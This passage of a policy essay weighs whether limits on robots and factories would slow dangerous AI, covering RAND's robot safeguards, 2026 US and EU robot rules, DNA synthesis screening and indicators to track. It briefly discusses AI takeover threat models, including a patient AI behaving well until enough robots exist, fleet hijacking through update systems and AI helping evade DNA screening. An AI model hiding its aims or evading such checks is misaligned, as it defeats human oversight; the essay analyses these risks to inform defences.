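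Automated industry could end poverty, but its owners might keep most of the output or spend it on weapons. Even a small share would make a great difference to the poorest people. If output grew tenfold, 5% of it would equal half of everything the world produces today. A ten-year delay would leave many people to live and die in poverty that automated industry could have ended.

Cheap production also makes defences easier to build. In a pandemic, an attacker may need only a small amount of a pathogen, while defenders may have to equip billions of people. If protective masks cost $20 each, supplying 8 billion people would cost $160 billion, and making and delivering the masks would take an enormous effort. A shortage of factories in this case hampers defenders more than attackers. Automated laboratories could also develop vaccines sooner, and automated factories could build spare transformers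 to keep in stock for damaged power grids.

For other threats, the balance is less favourable. Drones can be used to defend or attack a city, so more factories would increase both capabilities. Vermeer and colleagues judge that the benefits of capable robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts. But the robots that worry them most are mobile and dexterous, and much the same abilities would make them both useful and dangerous.

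### What delay does

Any limit that lasts gives people more time to make decisions, and they may need it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the changes of the past century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Slow factories and slow experiments would spread such decisions out.

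The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control incidents or responding to them. They hadn't agreed which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. If they still hadn't agreed ten years later, they would have wasted most of the delay.

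AI systems without bodies could do some of the preparation, such as fixing software flaws and designing better vaccines. People could also study the systems' behaviour while it was still fairly easy to switch them off. An AI system that tried to take control too early might fail and reveal its aims. This warning is perhaps the greatest benefit of delay, but it depends on systems making visible mistakes, and a patient system might behave well until enough robots existed.

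Delay has another drawback, because AI software would keep improving in the meantime. Suppose factories start with 100,000 useful robots in 2030 and the number doubles every year. It would reach about 100 million in 2040. Now suppose hardware problems delay the start until 2040, but better AI then lets the number double every six months. It would reach about 100 million in 2045. People would have five extra years before there were that many robots, but the build-up would take five years instead of ten, and much more capable AI systems would control the robots from the beginning.

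How suddenly the change happens also depends on whether robot bodies or robot skills arrive last. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers a case where robots' skills improve suddenly but companies still have to manufacture the bodies. Going from 100,000 humanoids to 10 million would take nearly seven years if the number doubled every year. Governments would see the factories being built and could still change their policies.

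If skill were the last limit to fall, the risk might rise with almost no warning. Companies could sell tens of millions of strong, dexterous robots while the software was still mediocre, and customers might use them only for simple jobs. One software update could then make all of them skilled, no matter who controlled them. The world is far from that position in late 2026, because humanoid robots are still rare and most industrial robots are fixed in place.

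## Whether to slow, restrict or only watch the removal of these limits

If one software update could make millions of robots skilled, a government would want safeguards in place before people bought the robots. How much those safeguards are worth depends on which of the three views is right.

People who think physical limits protect little will want to work mainly on the AI systems themselves, by testing their goals, preventing their theft and finding unauthorized copies. A ban on humanoid robots would do little to prevent Karnofsky's scenario, which starts with human helpers and rented servers. People who expect the limits to fall fast will want rules for robots and automated factories while there are still few of them. People who expect the limits to last can rely more on ordinary product-safety law and on resilience, for example by keeping human repair crews for the power grid.

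Rules adopted too early might burden a small industry for years with little benefit. But if a government took five years to write its rules while the number of robots doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many robots by the end, most of them built without the safeguards the rules would require. This is a good reason to adopt cheap measures early, but a much weaker reason to adopt expensive ones.

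### RAND's safeguards for robots

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their proposals in three layers, starting with design. A robot that malfunctions should move somewhere safe, such as a corner of the room or the side of the road, and people should monitor the critical moments of any hazardous operation. Designers should also give a robot only the abilities its job requires, a principle that computer security experts call "least functionality". For example, a gardening robot can be slow, and a parcel-sorting robot doesn't need legs or a computer powerful enough to run an AGI.

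Specialised robots are therefore safer, but some jobs need dangerous abilities. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength of robots that care for elderly people so that they don't pinch anyone, but a robot that can lift an adult out of bed will still be strong enough to hurt them.

The second layer is security, which would require manufacturers to protect robots against tampering and hacking. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception, except over an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers, and allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged in at an authorised charging station. These rules would make it harder to hijack robots while they work. They would help less if an attacker had broken into the manufacturer's update system, because the charging stations would then install the attacker's software. If the robots charged every day,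 the whole fleet could have that software within about a day. Updating a few robots first and waiting a week would give engineers a better chance of noticing the attack before it reached the rest.

The third layer is law, which could make manufacturers liable for harm, set compulsory standards and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues would ban the civilian sale of armed, generally capable robots that run on AGI. They also suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, and keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots. That last ban would be hard to define. Physical Intelligence already builds its robot models on a general vision-language model, so a regulator would have to decide how general a model could be before the ban applied.

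Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are few, if any, comprehensive restrictions on robots' abilities that governments could be sure they wouldn't regret. A country that banned robots with both mobility and dexterity would give up much of their economic benefit. Companies might also design robots that complied with the wording of a ban but defeated its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. The paper therefore recommends restricting robots according to where they are used. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner would be allowed in most homes but banned from a military command centre.

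### Robot rules in late 2026

American rules are mostly about where robots come from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves devices that use radio, and in July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it will not approve. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a government finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans. According to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), the rule covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged robots, whatever the manufacturer's nationality. Models approved before 28 July can stay on sale. The Department of War can exempt newer models and has done so in batches since September.

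The government is also considering trade restrictions, which could include tariffs or quotas. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) opened an investigation on 2 September 2025 into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. On 28 October 2026, President Trump declared that they did but imposed no tariffs (The Straits Times, *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*). He ordered talks with trading partners and a progress report within 180 days, a deadline that Mintz puts at about 26 April 2027.

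These measures could make it harder for a foreign government to reach American homes and factories through a manufacturer it controls, which is one of RAND's main worries. They might also slow the spread of robots by making them more expensive. But neither measure limits what a robot can do, and an American-made humanoid with strong hands and poor security would be unaffected. In the longer term, the government wants more robots made in the United States. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that Trump's proclamation treats expanding American manufacturing as a strategic objective and mentions possible incentives for investment.

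European rules apply to robots as machines and as connected products. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related controls against accidental or deliberate corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act will add duties to fix security flaws, and most of these duties will apply from December 2027. Neither law was written specifically for humanoids, and neither bans combining particular abilities in one robot. China's government has mainly promoted humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues cite its goal of building, by 2025, a world-class system for developing them, backed by public resources.

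### Whether countries can hold back

Binder expects competition to defeat any attempt to stop automated industry. He argues that even if the United States and China agreed to forgo it, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation to break the agreement would also last, and he writes that "someone would say yes."

States have sometimes restricted a profitable technology for decades. Since the late 1990s the European Union has allowed farmers to grow almost no genetically modified crops. It did this without any agreement from its competitors, and farmers in North and South America planted the crops on a huge scale. Europe avoided some of the cost by continuing to import modified soya for animal feed. The restriction has since weakened for plants bred with newer methods. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for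 plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announces that the Parliament adopted rules in June 2026 that make these plants easier to obtain.

The control of chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more encouraging case. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased them out, restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and paid poorer members to switch. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which helped a great deal. When factories in eastern China apparently resumed making one of the banned chemicals in the 2010s, scientists found evidence of this in air samples, and emissions fell again after they published their results.

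Europe could hold back on modified crops because they gave its competitors only a modest advantage. With automated industry, a few years of restraint could leave a country facing a rival with several times its production. A country that feared for its safety would find that hard to accept, so Binder's argument is convincing when each country decides alone.

Binder's argument is less convincing if the main suppliers of chips and machine tools act together, as countries did under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Other countries would then struggle to import what they need to build robots. But such an agreement would be much harder to reach, because robots have no harmless substitute that is equally profitable. In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments both want more robots, as Binder predicts.

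### Where suppliers can check

Governments can also let a technology spread but check particular purchases. An AI system or a criminal trying to obtain a dangerous physical product may have to order something from a company, and the company can ask who the customer is.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA are the most developed example. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the standards institute NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers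 benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Researchers who break the rules could immediately lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, for whom screening remains voluntary under federal policy. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have backed compulsory screening in an open letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

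The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would require all suppliers of synthetic genes to screen their orders and customers, but Congress hasn't passed it. California enacted its own law on the subject on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). An earlier version of the California bill, summarised in California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), covered both DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines but capped the civil penalty at only $1,000.

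The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes biosecurity safeguards, but Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that full negotiations hadn't begun by mid-2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening anyway, to keep access to American customers.

Even compulsory screening would miss some orders. Most current systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins. Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles them, or help someone divide a design into parts that each look harmless. NIST is supposed to test the screeners by trying to defeat them, which should help with the first problem. Solving the second also requires suppliers to share information about customers.

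Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, can make similar checks but face fewer rules about doing so. American law requires laboratories to register if they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A policy of July 2026 adds oversight of high-risk research. The director of the National Institutes of Health says it holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). These rules concentrate on dangerous materials and types of research. For ordinary work, a contract laboratory largely decides for itself how closely to examine a customer's identity and purpose. A customer could also split an experiment between several laboratories.

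Machine-tool makers face older and firmer rules. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, require licences to export the most precise machine tools, and some have added controls on metal 3D printers. Some manufacturers also fit a sensor that locks a machine if somebody moves it without permission. Export licences don't cover sales within a country, and they do little to control less precise tools or machines that intermediaries resell. Russian arms factories have kept getting foreign machine tools since 2022 despite much broader sanctions. The American investigation into robotics also covered machine tools, but only imports, so it does nothing to stop a dangerous buyer abroad.

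Robot software updates get the least checking. The FCC's ban would have stopped updates to foreign-made robots already approved for sale, so the agency waived that part. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security fixes, until at least 1 January 2029. Without them, known flaws would have stayed open to hackers. But the waiver also lets foreign manufacturers keep changing robots that the government fears somebody could take over. It doesn't require an independent inspector to examine each update, and the FCC's rule doesn't make American manufacturers submit theirs. Releasing updates in stages is voluntary, and even an inspector might miss a harmful change hidden in a large robot model, because nobody can tell how such a model will behave by reading its parameters.

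### What to watch

Cotra and Lee disagreed in their debate about when the limits will fall, but they largely agreed on four indicators to measure.

| Indicator | What would suggest that limits are falling | Who measures it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Steady improvement in dexterity and touch | NIST has published test methods, but there seems to be no regular public record of progress |
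| Cost and repair | Cheap robots that run for years with few repairs | Some makers publish prices or sales revenue; repair records are mostly private |
| Production | Rapid growth in useful humanoids | The IFR and several research firms, with totals that differ about threefold |
| Automation of the chip supply chain | Fewer tasks that need people, from mines to chip factories | The IFR counts robots by industry, but nobody seems to have mapped the whole chain |

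The most data is available on production, but Lee cares more about cost and repair, which shipment counts leave out. Counts also go out of date quickly. If the number of robots doubled every six months, a nine-month-old count would be too low by a factor of nearly three. Governments could ask manufacturers to report how many hours their robots run between failures, as airlines already report serious faults in aircraft. That would cost far less than restricting the robots.

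Cotra and Lee would interpret some results differently. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still doing essential work alongside specialised machines. Cotra would count any machine that took over tasks in the chip supply chain, and would expect slower progress only if automation of that chain stalled. The map she wants would help settle their disagreement, because it would record how many people were still needed regardless of the robots' form.

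None of the four indicators would give much warning of a route through new biology or nanotechnology, so someone watching only robot factories could miss it.
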